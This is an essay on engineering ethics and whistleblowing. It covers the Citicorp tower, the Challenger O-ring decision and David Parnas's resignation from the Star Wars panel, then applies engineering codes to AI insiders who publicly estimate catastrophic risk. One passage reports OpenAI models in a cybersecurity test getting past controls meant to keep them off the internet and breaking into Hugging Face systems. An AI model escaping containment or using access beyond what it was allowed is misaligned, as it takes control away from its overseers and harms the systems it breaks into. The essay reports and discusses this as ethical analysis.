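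LeMessurier considered saying nothing, but he went to Citicorp and then to city officials, and they agreed on repairs. Welders worked each night until daybreak, before office workers arrived. According to 99% Invisible, 2,500 Red Cross volunteers stood by and three weather services watched for storms around the clock. Nobody told the building's occupants about the danger, even when Hurricane Ella was moving up the coast. The hurricane never made landfall, the city's newspapers were on strike, and the story stayed secret until Morgenstern published it in 1995.

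Teachers of engineering ethics have often treated LeMessurier as a model. The Online Ethics Center's *William LeMessurier* presents his story as "a lesson in professional behavior". Others are less sure. Kremer asks in the subtitle of *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case* whether the case is an "Ethical Paragon or Chimera". According to a review in ENR, Michael Greenburg's book on the tower takes away some, but not all, of the credit LeMessurier had earned by admitting his mistake.

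He would not have violated NSPE's current rule II.1.a, because nobody overruled him and he told both his client and the city anyway. Case 90-5, which NSPE's board decided later, is a harder comparison. A landlord's lawyer had hired an engineer to inspect an apartment building, and the engineer found structural defects that he thought were an immediate threat to the tenants. The lawyer told him to keep quiet because of a lawsuit. The board decided that the engineer had to make "absolutely certain" that both the tenants and the public authorities knew at once.

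In the Citicorp case, LeMessurier did far better than an engineer who said nothing, but telling the client and the city was not enough. He should at least have pressed them to warn the occupants. People who worked in the tower might have preferred to stay away until the welders had finished, and secrecy took that choice from them. The case is arguably different from the landlord's, because Citicorp was repairing the defects and the city knew, while the landlord's side was hiding them. There might also have been time to evacuate, since forecasters can usually see a hurricane coming days ahead. An announcement might have caused panic, but Citicorp also had an obvious interest in avoiding embarrassment.

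Later analysis has raised doubts about whether diagonal winds were as dangerous as LeMessurier thought. That doesn't change what he owed the occupants in 1978, when he had good reason to believe the tower could fall.

### Where the duty to blow the whistle comes from

The codes require engineers to report some dangers, but they don't explain why anyone should risk a career to do it. The philosophers Richard De George and Michael Davis gave competing answers.

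De George developed his account in the early 1980s, partly in response to the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. He thought employees may blow the whistle if three conditions hold. The company's product or policy must threaten serious harm to the public. The employee must have reported the threat to their immediate superior. If that achieved nothing, the employee must also have tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board of directors if possible.

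Two further conditions turn this permission into a duty. The employee must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer of the danger. The employee must also have good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success must be worth the personal risk.

De George's view is less demanding than the ruling in Case 88-6, which didn't depend on whether state officials would have fixed the sewage works or whether the attempt was worth the engineer's job. It has the advantage of not requiring people to ruin themselves for nothing, but the duty disappears when employers behave worst. A company that avoids running safety tests leaves no documents to reveal, and one that punishes whistleblowers severely enough can make the risk outweigh any likely benefit. Davis pointed out that whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm they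 warn about. If so, few employees could expect to succeed, and De George's duty would seldom apply.

Davis co-wrote the commentary on engineering codes with Luegenbiehl and served on the task forces for ACM's code and the software engineers' code. *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) sets out his alternative, which bases the duty to disclose on the duty to avoid complicity in serious wrongdoing. In his view, people who work voluntarily for a legitimate organization must reveal what they learn through that work if they believe that the organization is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

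This view does not require a whistleblower to expect to prevent any harm, so it can explain why engineers might have a duty to testify after a disaster, as some did after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It also explains why the person who tested a boiler's valves has a reason to speak that an ordinary member of the public lacks.

But complicity leaves out people who could easily help. Suppose a cleaner at the boiler factory finds a memo showing that the valves will probably explode. The cleaner's work contributes nothing to the danger, so under Davis's theory the cleaner has no duty to warn anyone, even though an anonymous phone call might save lives. Davis could reply that the cleaner has an ordinary duty to prevent serious harm when doing so takes little sacrifice. That seems right, but the engineer has the same duty, so complicity cannot be the only reason to speak. More plausibly,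 complicity strengthens the duty and justifies asking people to make greater sacrifices. A researcher who helped train a dangerous AI model would then have to risk more to warn others than a receptionist who happened to see the test results.

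## The Challenger engineers' warning and the executive who reversed it

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. Thiokol's managers overruled them. Teachers of engineering ethics often use the case, partly because Robert Lund, the executive whose change of mind mattered most, was the company's vice president for engineering.

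Most of the evidence comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. It began questioning the participants within weeks of the accident.

### The joint and its history

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Where two segments met, a tongue on one fitted into a groove on the other. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap, with the second ring as a backup. A layer of putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push on the putty, which would compress the air behind it and force the first ring into the gap.

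The same pressure bent the metal and widened the gap, which was fully open after 0.6 seconds. The ring therefore had to spring back into shape quickly, and cold rubber springs back slowly. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart at roughly the speed of the real joint. The Rogers Commission reported that the ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F and lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

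Engineers had known since a 1977 test that the gap widened. That year Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Thiokol did not expect serious trouble. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eaten into one of the O-rings. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup, and listed the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA then waived its requirement for a backup and kept flying.

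In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Hot gas blew past the first ring in two of the joints between booster segments and blackened the grease behind it. That June, engineers who took apart a booster from an April flight found worse damage in a different joint, at the nozzle. The first ring there had never sealed, and the second had begun to erode.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, wrote to Lund about this on 31 July 1985. He warned that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a team to work only on the problem. Lund announced a task force in August, but that month Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed certain checks. The task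 force struggled to get help from the rest of the company, and in October Robert Ebeling, one of Thiokol's engineering managers, began a report with "HELP!"

### The evening of 27 January

Forecasters expected 26°F at the planned launch time. When Ebeling heard this, he called a meeting of engineers in Utah, then telephoned Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project and was in Florida for the launch. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that he had asked for Lund to be involved and had wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

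The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time and linked Thiokol in Utah with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the rocket cases, argued that cold would slow the O-rings. Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch until the rings were at least 53°F.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at Thiokol's advice, but added that he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He later accepted that he might have said something about having to wait until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty.

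Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive in the room, opened the private discussion by saying that a management decision was necessary. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, but stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly tried to persuade them with photographs of the soot from earlier flights. Mason then turned to Lund and, by Boisjoly's account, asked him to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund joined Mason and two other vice presidents, Joe Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, in recommending launch. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

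Lund attributed his decision to a change in the burden of proof, and told the commission, "I should have detected that, but I did not." Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that the motor was ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove that it would fail, and he couldn't.

When the teleconference resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. In Florida, McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz after the call. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had told them to fly outside the range in which the motor had passed its tests. They replied that the decision was not his concern.

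Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning. The air temperature was 36°F, and the Rogers Commission estimated that the coldest part of the joint that failed was about 28°F.

### Who knew

Four officials with senior roles in the launch testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. They included the launch director, the head of NASA's spaceflight programme, and Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy thought the booster managers had settled the matter and did not need to report it to their superiors. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, said that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least have mentioned it to the pilot.

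The crew almost certainly did not know either, and nobody told the public. John Young, the head of the astronaut office, later called the joint's seal "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

The commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Several officials said the same about themselves, but that is easy to say after a disaster. Hardy's statement that he would not overrule Thiokol is better evidence, because he made it before the launch. The engineers' objection probably would have stopped the launch if Thiokol's managers had stood by it.

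### What each of them owed

The codes of the mid-1980s already covered most of this. NSPE's code required engineers to hold public safety paramount and to notify an appropriate authority when overruled, and IEEE's required members to protect public safety. Neither code exempted engineers who had become managers.

It is unclear whether Boisjoly, Thompson, McDonald, Lund or Mason held an engineering licence at the time or belonged to a society with such a code. When Rogers asked McDonald if he was an engineer, he cited a degree in chemical engineering and a master's in engineering administration but did not mention a licence. Many states would not have required one, because of the industrial exemption. The codes are therefore more useful here for judging what these men did than as rules enforceable against them.

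By Luegenbiehl and Davis's test, the crew counted as "the public" even though they had volunteered for a dangerous job, because they lacked the information to protect themselves. The crew, which included a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, had accepted the general risks of spaceflight, but they could not have accepted the risk from a seal that their own office had not heard about.

Lund had the clearest duty and did the most to breach it. He had received Boisjoly's memo six months earlier, he had presented the case for delay himself, and his job was to give the company's engineering judgment. Michael Davis has argued that an engineering code bound Lund whether or not he had agreed to one. In Lund's defence, he seems to have wanted help; another Thiokol engineer, Larry Sayer, remembered that Lund looked round at the people who had prepared the data and nobody spoke.

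Mason asked Lund to set aside the engineering judgment that the company employed him to give. Managers can weigh schedules and customers, and someone has to decide when engineers disagree, but here the engineers who spoke all agreed, and other people's lives were at risk. Mason told investigators that he had treated the decision as an engineering judgment and that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. If so, it is hard to see why Lund needed to stop thinking as an engineer.

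Boisjoly and Thompson did everything the codes required inside the company, and Boisjoly believed that this was enough. "I had my say," he testified, adding that he would never take away management's right to decide after hearing an engineer. But NSPE's rule required more. By the standard its board applied to the city engineer in Case 88-6, two years after the accident, the engineers should have gone beyond Thiokol's managers and Marshall's booster managers and tried to reach someone higher up at NASA.

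That would have been a lot to ask of engineers in Utah, late at night, with about twelve hours left. They may also have assumed that Marshall would pass their concerns on. Texas A&M University's *The Space Shuttle Challenger Disaster*, a teaching case, notes that Boisjoly had a family to support and would have struggled to find another job at his age. But when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, Boisjoly or Thompson could have taken the much smaller step of telling Hardy that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch.

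McDonald went further than anyone else by arguing directly with the customer after his own company had given in, but he did not take the matter past Mulloy and Reinartz to Aldrich. In December 1985 he had also written to Marshall asking it to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed the joint. When Rogers asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, why he wanted to close the problem, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff then marked it as closed, by mistake according to Mulloy, so it did not come up as an open issue in the review before Challenger's flight.

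### Vaughan's account

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who published a long study of the decision in 1996, thinks the usual account of it is mostly wrong. In that account, managers silenced engineers' safety concerns to protect the schedule. The Rogers Commission came close to this view when it concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer".

*Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* (Lynch and Kline, 2000) sets out Vaughan's argument and what it means for teaching. Vaughan found that the managers followed NASA's accepted procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Under those procedures, experienced engineers in management posts made the decision when the working engineers could not agree or could not prove their case. Larry Wear, who managed the booster motors at Marshall, said that everyone who took part in the teleconference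 was an engineer by training, so the group did not divide neatly into engineers and managers.

Vaughan argues that the important mistakes came earlier and looked reasonable at the time. Each time a shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, the engineers and managers studied the damage, found that the joint had still held, and counted that much damage as acceptable on the next flight. She calls this the "normalization of deviance". As a result, the engineers were arguing against their own earlier conclusions by January 1986. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, had described a similar process as "a kind of Russian roulette", in which people lower their standards a little each time they get away with it.

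Vaughan also answers Lund's complaint that NASA had reversed the burden of proof. She argues that NASA's managers questioned every recommendation hard, whether it was to launch or to delay. This felt like a new rule to Thiokol because the company was used to defending a launch, not a delay.

Lynch and Kline point out that if any one engineer could veto a launch, the shuttle might never have flown. Hans Mark, who had been NASA's deputy head, took part in twelve launch decisions, and each time some engineers opposed the launch because they feared that a part would fail catastrophically.

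I would expect most readers to find this more convincing than a story about villains, but it does not excuse the decision.

Questioning both recommendations equally hard makes sense only if both mistakes are equally bad. A needless delay would have wasted some of NASA's time and money, while a wrong launch could kill seven people. The commission's finding about the customer may also be partly right. Lund's testimony suggests that Marshall's displeasure made him doubt his own engineers, without anyone deciding to risk lives for a contract.

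Vaughan's account also shows a weakness in NSPE's condition that engineers must first be overruled. The Challenger engineers were not overruled until about twelve hours before the launch, when it was almost too late to act. A duty like the one in IEEE's current code would have applied by July 1985, when Boisjoly wrote his memo and there were still six months to tell someone outside the booster programme.

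### Whether the data supported the engineers

Mulloy and Hardy had a reasonable complaint about the evidence. Boisjoly's main example was the flight at 53°F, but hot gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Mulloy also cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test rig rather than a real joint. Lynch and Kline conclude that, by engineers' own standards, Thiokol's engineers had not shown that cold caused the damage.

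The participants compared only the flights on which the O-rings had suffered damage, and those were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above. If the seven damaged flights had fallen at random among the 24, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the results, but the evidence is still much stronger than any presented that night. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the statistician Edward Tufte has argued that showing all the data might have changed the outcome.

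Even the full record could not show what would happen at 28°F, since no shuttle had flown in anything like that cold, and this uncertainty was a reason to wait. The engineers needed to show only that nobody had good grounds to think the joint would hold, not that it would fail, and the bench tests of cold rubber supported them. The exact limit of 53°F was harder to defend because it was just the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. McDonald said he could see why NASA objected to it, but not why NASA would accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature for which the motor was supposed to be qualified.

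### What happened to the engineers

McDonald and Boisjoly told the commission about the teleconference, and Thiokol moved both out of their roles. After members of Congress protested, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Shuttles began flying again with the new design in 1988. McDonald stayed at the company until he retired in 2001 and later co-wrote a book about the accident.

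Boisjoly fared much worse. He felt that colleagues and managers had shut him out, became ill with stress and left the company. In 1987 he sued Morton Thiokol for the harm to himself and under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. A federal judge in Utah dismissed his claims in 1988. The judge rejected the fraud claim partly on the ground that the launch recommendation was an engineering judgment and not a statement of fact that could be true or false. That same year the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave Boisjoly its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. He later lectured widely on engineering ethics.

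Ebeling raised the alarm that afternoon but did not confront the managers that evening, and he said on television in 1996 that he should have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center.

### From Lund to the head of an AI company

Lund's case is most relevant to executives who understand the technology they sell. Suppose an AI company's safety researchers advise against releasing a model because it might help someone build a biological weapon. The chief executive, who has a doctorate in science and has read the results, releases it anyway to keep a large customer. Calling this a business decision would not change what the executive knew. Demanding that the researchers prove the model will cause a disaster would be just as bad, when the company would normally have to show that the model is safe.

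AI companies could also normalize deviance. If a company releases a model that behaved dangerously in testing and nothing terrible happens, its staff may accept the same behaviour in the next model. Feynman compared this kind of reasoning to Russian roulette, and more capable models could make each release more dangerous.

In other ways the Challenger case is much easier. Thiokol's engineers were worried about a known fault in a particular part, and they had photographs of the damage, test results and data from 24 earlier flights. An AI executive who fears human extinction has no earlier case to study, and experts disagree about how such a disaster would happen, or whether it would. The engineers also had only one launch to stop, and a few officials could stop it, whereas AI companies release models repeatedly and no single official can halt them all.

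Boisjoly and McDonald also had only one night to act, which excuses a good deal. AI executives who have worried about catastrophe for years have had plenty of time to decide whom to tell, and some have told the public. But Thiokol's engineers could say exactly when they would withdraw their objection, which was once the O-rings were at 53°F, and few people who fear an AI catastrophe can name a condition as definite.

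## Whether a belief about catastrophic risk is a danger that must be disclosed

The Thiokol engineers could show their managers photographs of soot. People at AI companies who fear a catastrophe usually offer an estimated probability instead, and a code of ethics less clearly requires anyone to disclose that.

### What AI insiders said in September 2026

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had understood but were racing anyway because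 they trusted no rival to be as careful.

Two of his colleagues at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. He wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more worried.

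Company leaders had already given figures of this size. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which also cites an estimate by Elon Musk of up to 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its risks, told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of AI.

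These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Hubinger estimated the chance that everyone dies within ten years, while "really, really badly" could cover much milder outcomes. Axios also points out that a 10% estimate inside an AI lab can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

Some critics think such figures have no basis. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who takes the risks of cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill everyone. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the fears a "doom loop". The science writer Philip Ball objects less to the numbers than to the idea that the people who build AI must know best about its dangers, which he argues in *We’re all going to die, but not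 from AI* the industry has cultivated for years. He has a point, since training a language model does not teach anyone to forecast the fate of civilisation. But Coxon left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he at least was probably not trying to raise the company's value.

### The argument from belief to disclosure

The case for saying that such people must disclose what they believe runs roughly as follows:

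1. The codes require members to disclose factors that might endanger the public.
2. A sincere expert estimate that AI could cause a catastrophe is such a factor.
3. So an expert who holds that estimate must disclose it.

The first premise describes IEEE's code well and is nearly true of ACM's. It is not true of NSPE's, whose reporting rule covers only engineers who have been overruled. NSPE's honesty rules matter more here.

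The second premise is false as stated. A factor that endangers the public is something in the world, such as a crack in a dam, and an engineer's belief that the dam will burst endangers nobody. For AI, such factors would include a model's behaviour in tests or the lack of any reliable way to control a more capable model. The premise is defensible if weakened to the claim that an expert who sincerely expects a catastrophe usually has such factors in mind. IEEE's promise would then cover the grounds for the estimate more than the estimate itself. An executive who announces a figure of 15% but keeps the worrying test results secret has therefore disclosed too little, while publishing all the results without a figure may be enough.

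The number still has some value. If an airline's mechanics refused to let their own families fly on its planes, passengers would want to know, even though the refusal is not a mechanical fault, because mechanics notice things that passengers can't. The beliefs of people who have worked with unreleased AI models are evidence in the same way. This makes Marks's remark about senior staff interesting, since senior staff probably see more than anyone else. Another possible explanation is that people who already worried about AI were among the first to join companies like Anthropic and have since risen to the top.

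### Knowledge, competence and care

NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires public opinions to rest on knowledge of the facts and competence in the subject. In Hubinger's post, the claim that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence meets this test better than the estimate of more than 10%. The first claim is about his own field and employer, and few people are better placed to make it. The estimate depends on biology, military technology and how governments would react, as well as on AI, and nobody is competent in all of those. An engineer under NSPE's code could state the first claim flatly but should present the second as a personal estimate, as Hubinger did.

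The same test applies to an executive who tells the public that the danger is negligible, because that is also a technical opinion. If nobody knows enough to put the risk at 10%, then probably nobody knows enough to put it at zero either.

ACM's warning against "capricious or misguided" reports was more detailed in an earlier version of its code, which required the assessment of risk to be credible and suggested asking other computing professionals for advice. These conditions would exclude a programmer who reads one frightening post and tells a newspaper that his employer's chatbot is about to kill everyone, but not a specialist who has considered his estimate for years and discussed it with others in the field. The 2022 survey gives Hubinger's estimate some support, but not much. His figure is close to the typical answer about losing control of AI, but people in one field tend to read the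 same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

ACM expects computing professionals to be forthright about circumstances that might create a conflict of interest. An employee who owns shares in an AI company should therefore say so, whether they are warning about the danger of AI or playing it down.

Experts may disagree about catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. This helped persuade Coxon to speak out. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, regards such events as security incidents that better security practices could address, though he declines to predict the future. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*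 (2026) sets out both views. The two men agree on what happened but disagree about what it means, and outsiders can judge that disagreement only if companies disclose the incidents.

Disagreement among experts also lowers a reasonable estimate of the risk less than one might think. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a one in four chance that the experts who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% are right, and a three in four chance that the true figure is 0.1%. Her own estimate should be about 2.6% (a quarter of 10%, plus three quarters of 0.1%). If the worried experts stay silent and she hears only from the others, she will plan for a risk of 0.1%, which is about 26 times smaller. So an expert who might be wrong has a reason to mention the disagreement, but not a good reason to say nothing.

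### David Parnas and missile defence

David Parnas, a computing expert and professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, faced a similar choice in 1985. Two years earlier, President Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon had set up the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", to find ways of shooting them down. Parnas joined a panel that advised on the computing and paid $1,000 a day. He went to its first meeting, spent two weeks writing papers on the problems, and resigned on 28 June.

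The papers are short and need little technical knowledge. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that software becomes reliable only when people test it in realistic conditions and fix the faults they find. Nobody could test strategic defense software in a real nuclear attack. The attacker would choose decoys and tactics that the programmers could not know in advance, and the battle would end before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever be confident that the system would work, because even if the programmers happened to write the software perfectly, they would have no way of knowing. He did not predict that it would fail.

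His resignation letter is in a White House folder at the Reagan Library, *CHRON September 1985 (3)*. In it he declined further payment for work he considered useless, staked his professional reputation on his conclusions, and said scientists and engineers had a duty to tell the President and the public that they could not do what Reagan had asked. Four days later he sent the letter and the papers to the President's science adviser. By September a National Security Council official had attached them to a briefing note for John Poindexter, the deputy national security adviser, so the warning reached people who could act on it.

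Parnas told the Pentagon that it would easily find experts who disagreed with him, and it did. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported that Commander James Offutt, to whom Parnas had addressed the letter, conceded that existing programming methods would probably not be reliable enough, but replied that the programme existed to find better ones. Others thought Parnas had been hasty. Charles Seitz, who stayed on the panel, said he was not convinced either way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. In a letter that July, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, accused scientists who called the software impossible of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against missile defence (McCarthy, 1985).

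That charge does not fit Parnas well. He had spent more than 20 years on software engineering research, including more than eight on software for military aircraft, and he kept political arguments out of the papers. In December he defended his view before a Senate subcommittee, where Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories argued that the telephone network works well even though its parts sometimes fail. According to Gordon (1985), in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, Parnas answered that the network has had long use and does not face an enemy trying to break it. In *“Star Wars” Revisited*, a teaching guide built around a debate between Parnas and Seitz, Bowyer (2002) finds that Seitz argued the system could be built but never really explained how to test it.

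The case is good support for the view that an expert should disclose a serious judgment even when other experts dispute it. Parnas gave his reasons in a form that others could check, and his opponents had to answer them. The closest parallel in AI is Marks's claim that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. Like Parnas's claim, it concerns what people have good grounds to trust. Critics could refute it by producing a method that works, whereas nobody can refute the 10% estimate before the decade is over. But Parnas thought the obstacle was permanent, while Marks was describing the present state of research.

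Parnas also risked less than many AI employees would. He had a university post. He had expected to lose his military contracts, but said in a 1987 interview with Peace Magazine, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, that he had not lost them.

### An executive who believes the risk is 15 percent

Suppose the head of an AI company privately puts the chance of a catastrophe within a decade at 15%. At a hearing, a legislator asks her how dangerous the technology is, and she replies that the risk is manageable. Assume for the moment that all three codes apply to her.

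If she wants the legislators to think she considers a catastrophe very unlikely, she has made a false statement. NSPE requires engineers to be "objective and truthful" in testimony, and ACM's code treats deliberately false or misleading claims as violations. IEEE members promise to be "honest and realistic" in stating estimates. She might reply that a forecast cannot be false until the decade is over, much as the judge in Boisjoly's case held about the launch recommendation. But she is also telling the legislators what she believes, and she knows whether that is true.

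She may have meant only that the right laws and a few more years of research would cut the risk to 1%. In that case "manageable" is sincere, but she has left out both the 15% and the conditions. NSPE's code requires engineers to include "all relevant and pertinent information" in testimony and to avoid statements that omit a material fact. A fact is material, roughly, if it could change the listener's decision. A legislator deciding whether to regulate AI would surely want to know that the witness sees about a one in seven chance of catastrophe.

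The ACM and IEEE codes lead to the same result less directly. The "appropriate parties" in ACM's principle 1.3, on honesty, must include legislators who ask about these problems. Principle 2.5 adds a special responsibility to give the public "objective, credible evaluations and testimony". Under IEEE's code, the omission matters mainly because she withheld both her estimate and the factors behind it. She could have satisfied all three codes in a few sentences by giving her figure, explaining what worries her, acknowledging that some experts put the risk far lower, and saying what would reduce it.

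Suppose there is no hearing and she says nothing. None of NSPE's specific rules requires her to speak, because she has made no statement and nobody has overruled her, though her silence could still violate the paramountcy clause. IEEE's promise and ACM's principle 2.5 do require her to speak, even if nobody asks. She would have to tell someone who can restrain the company, such as its board of directors or a government agency. Telling only her staff would not be enough, because they can't overrule her.

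A chief executive who has already published her estimate is in a better position. Anthropic's spokesperson said in September that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks", and Amodei has not hidden his 25% estimate. Earlier candour would not excuse a misleading answer at a hearing, though, because legislators should not have to search old interviews for a witness's views. Companies also have to disclose risks to investors before selling shares to the public. Nolan suggests that for AI companies these could include existential risks. It would be odd for investors to get a fuller warning than legislators.

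### A researcher with the same belief

A researcher on the same company's safety team also puts the risk at 15%, but he has not testified, so he has not lied or left anything out. NSPE's reporting rule would apply to him if he advised against a particular release and a manager overruled him. A general worry about where AI is heading would not be enough, because a manager would have no specific advice to overrule. IEEE's and ACM's codes would require him to speak up sooner, normally to his managers first.

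Internal reporting works best when managers do not know about the danger. If Marks is right about senior staff, this researcher's managers already know and are more worried than he is, so telling them again would achieve little. ACM's code allows for that situation, because leaders' failure to act can make whistleblowing necessary even when they share his fears.

He can state his own belief without revealing any company secrets. ACM's code forbids him to speak for the company without permission, but he can say, as Marks did, that he is speaking for himself. The test results behind his belief are confidential, so disclosing them raises all the difficulties of disclosing an employer's secrets. Perversely, he is much freer to give the public his estimate of the risk, which it can do little with, than to give it the evidence.

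The executive's testimony adds to the researcher's duties. Under ACM's principle 2.7, computing professionals should "respectfully address inaccurate or misleading information related to computing", so if he knows that she told legislators something she does not believe, he should try to correct it. NSPE's code would require him to report her violation. On Michael Davis's theory of complicity, either duty would be stronger if he had helped write her testimony. But he needs to know what she believes, and if he has only guessed it from her mood in meetings, he would be making the kind of report that ACM warns against.

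### Whether candour is enough

An executive could avoid all of these violations by stating the risk openly, and still continue building the technology. The codes give less guidance on that decision, because most of their detailed rules concern disclosure and few require anyone to stop.

NSPE's clearest rule on withdrawing from a project concerns plans that fall below engineering standards. Regulators and societies have not agreed on a standard for how much risk of human extinction an AI system may pose, so an executive could not easily violate one. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review went further in the drainage case, finding that the engineer could not ethically continue if the client refused to pay for safeguards. That engineer knew which safeguards would work. If Marks is right, AI companies don't yet know how to make superintelligence safe, which seems a stronger reason to stop than a client's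 refusal to pay.

ACM's principle 2.5 looks more demanding. Like AAAI's version, it requires developers to either reassess unpredictable risks frequently or not deploy the system. An executive could comply with the letter of this by releasing a model and reviewing its risks every month. That would be sensible for most software, because a company that finds a fault in its tax program can correct it. But if a company permanently loses control of an AI system between reviews, the next review comes too late to help. Only not deploying the system offers any protection against irreversible risks like this.

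The principle also concerns deployment, which may be too late, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were still being tested. ACM's broader principle 2.9, on security, suggests that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to implement the system, but the words "may be" leave the decision with the executive.

Executives who carry on usually argue that less careful competitors would take their place. If an executive puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% with her company developing AI and 18% without it, then on those figures stopping would make the public less safe, and the paramountcy clause would favour continuing. This is at least the right kind of argument, since it concerns the public's safety rather than her profits.

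However, this argument depends on the difference of three percentage points, which is much harder to estimate than the 15% itself, and someone who stands to make a fortune by continuing is badly placed to estimate it. NSPE's code forbids engineers to let conflicting interests influence their professional duties. The leaders of several companies may also each believe that theirs is the careful one, and they cannot all be right. An executive who sincerely relies on this argument should want rules that slow every company down together, because such rules would remove her reason for racing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he favours binding rules on the pace of development, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

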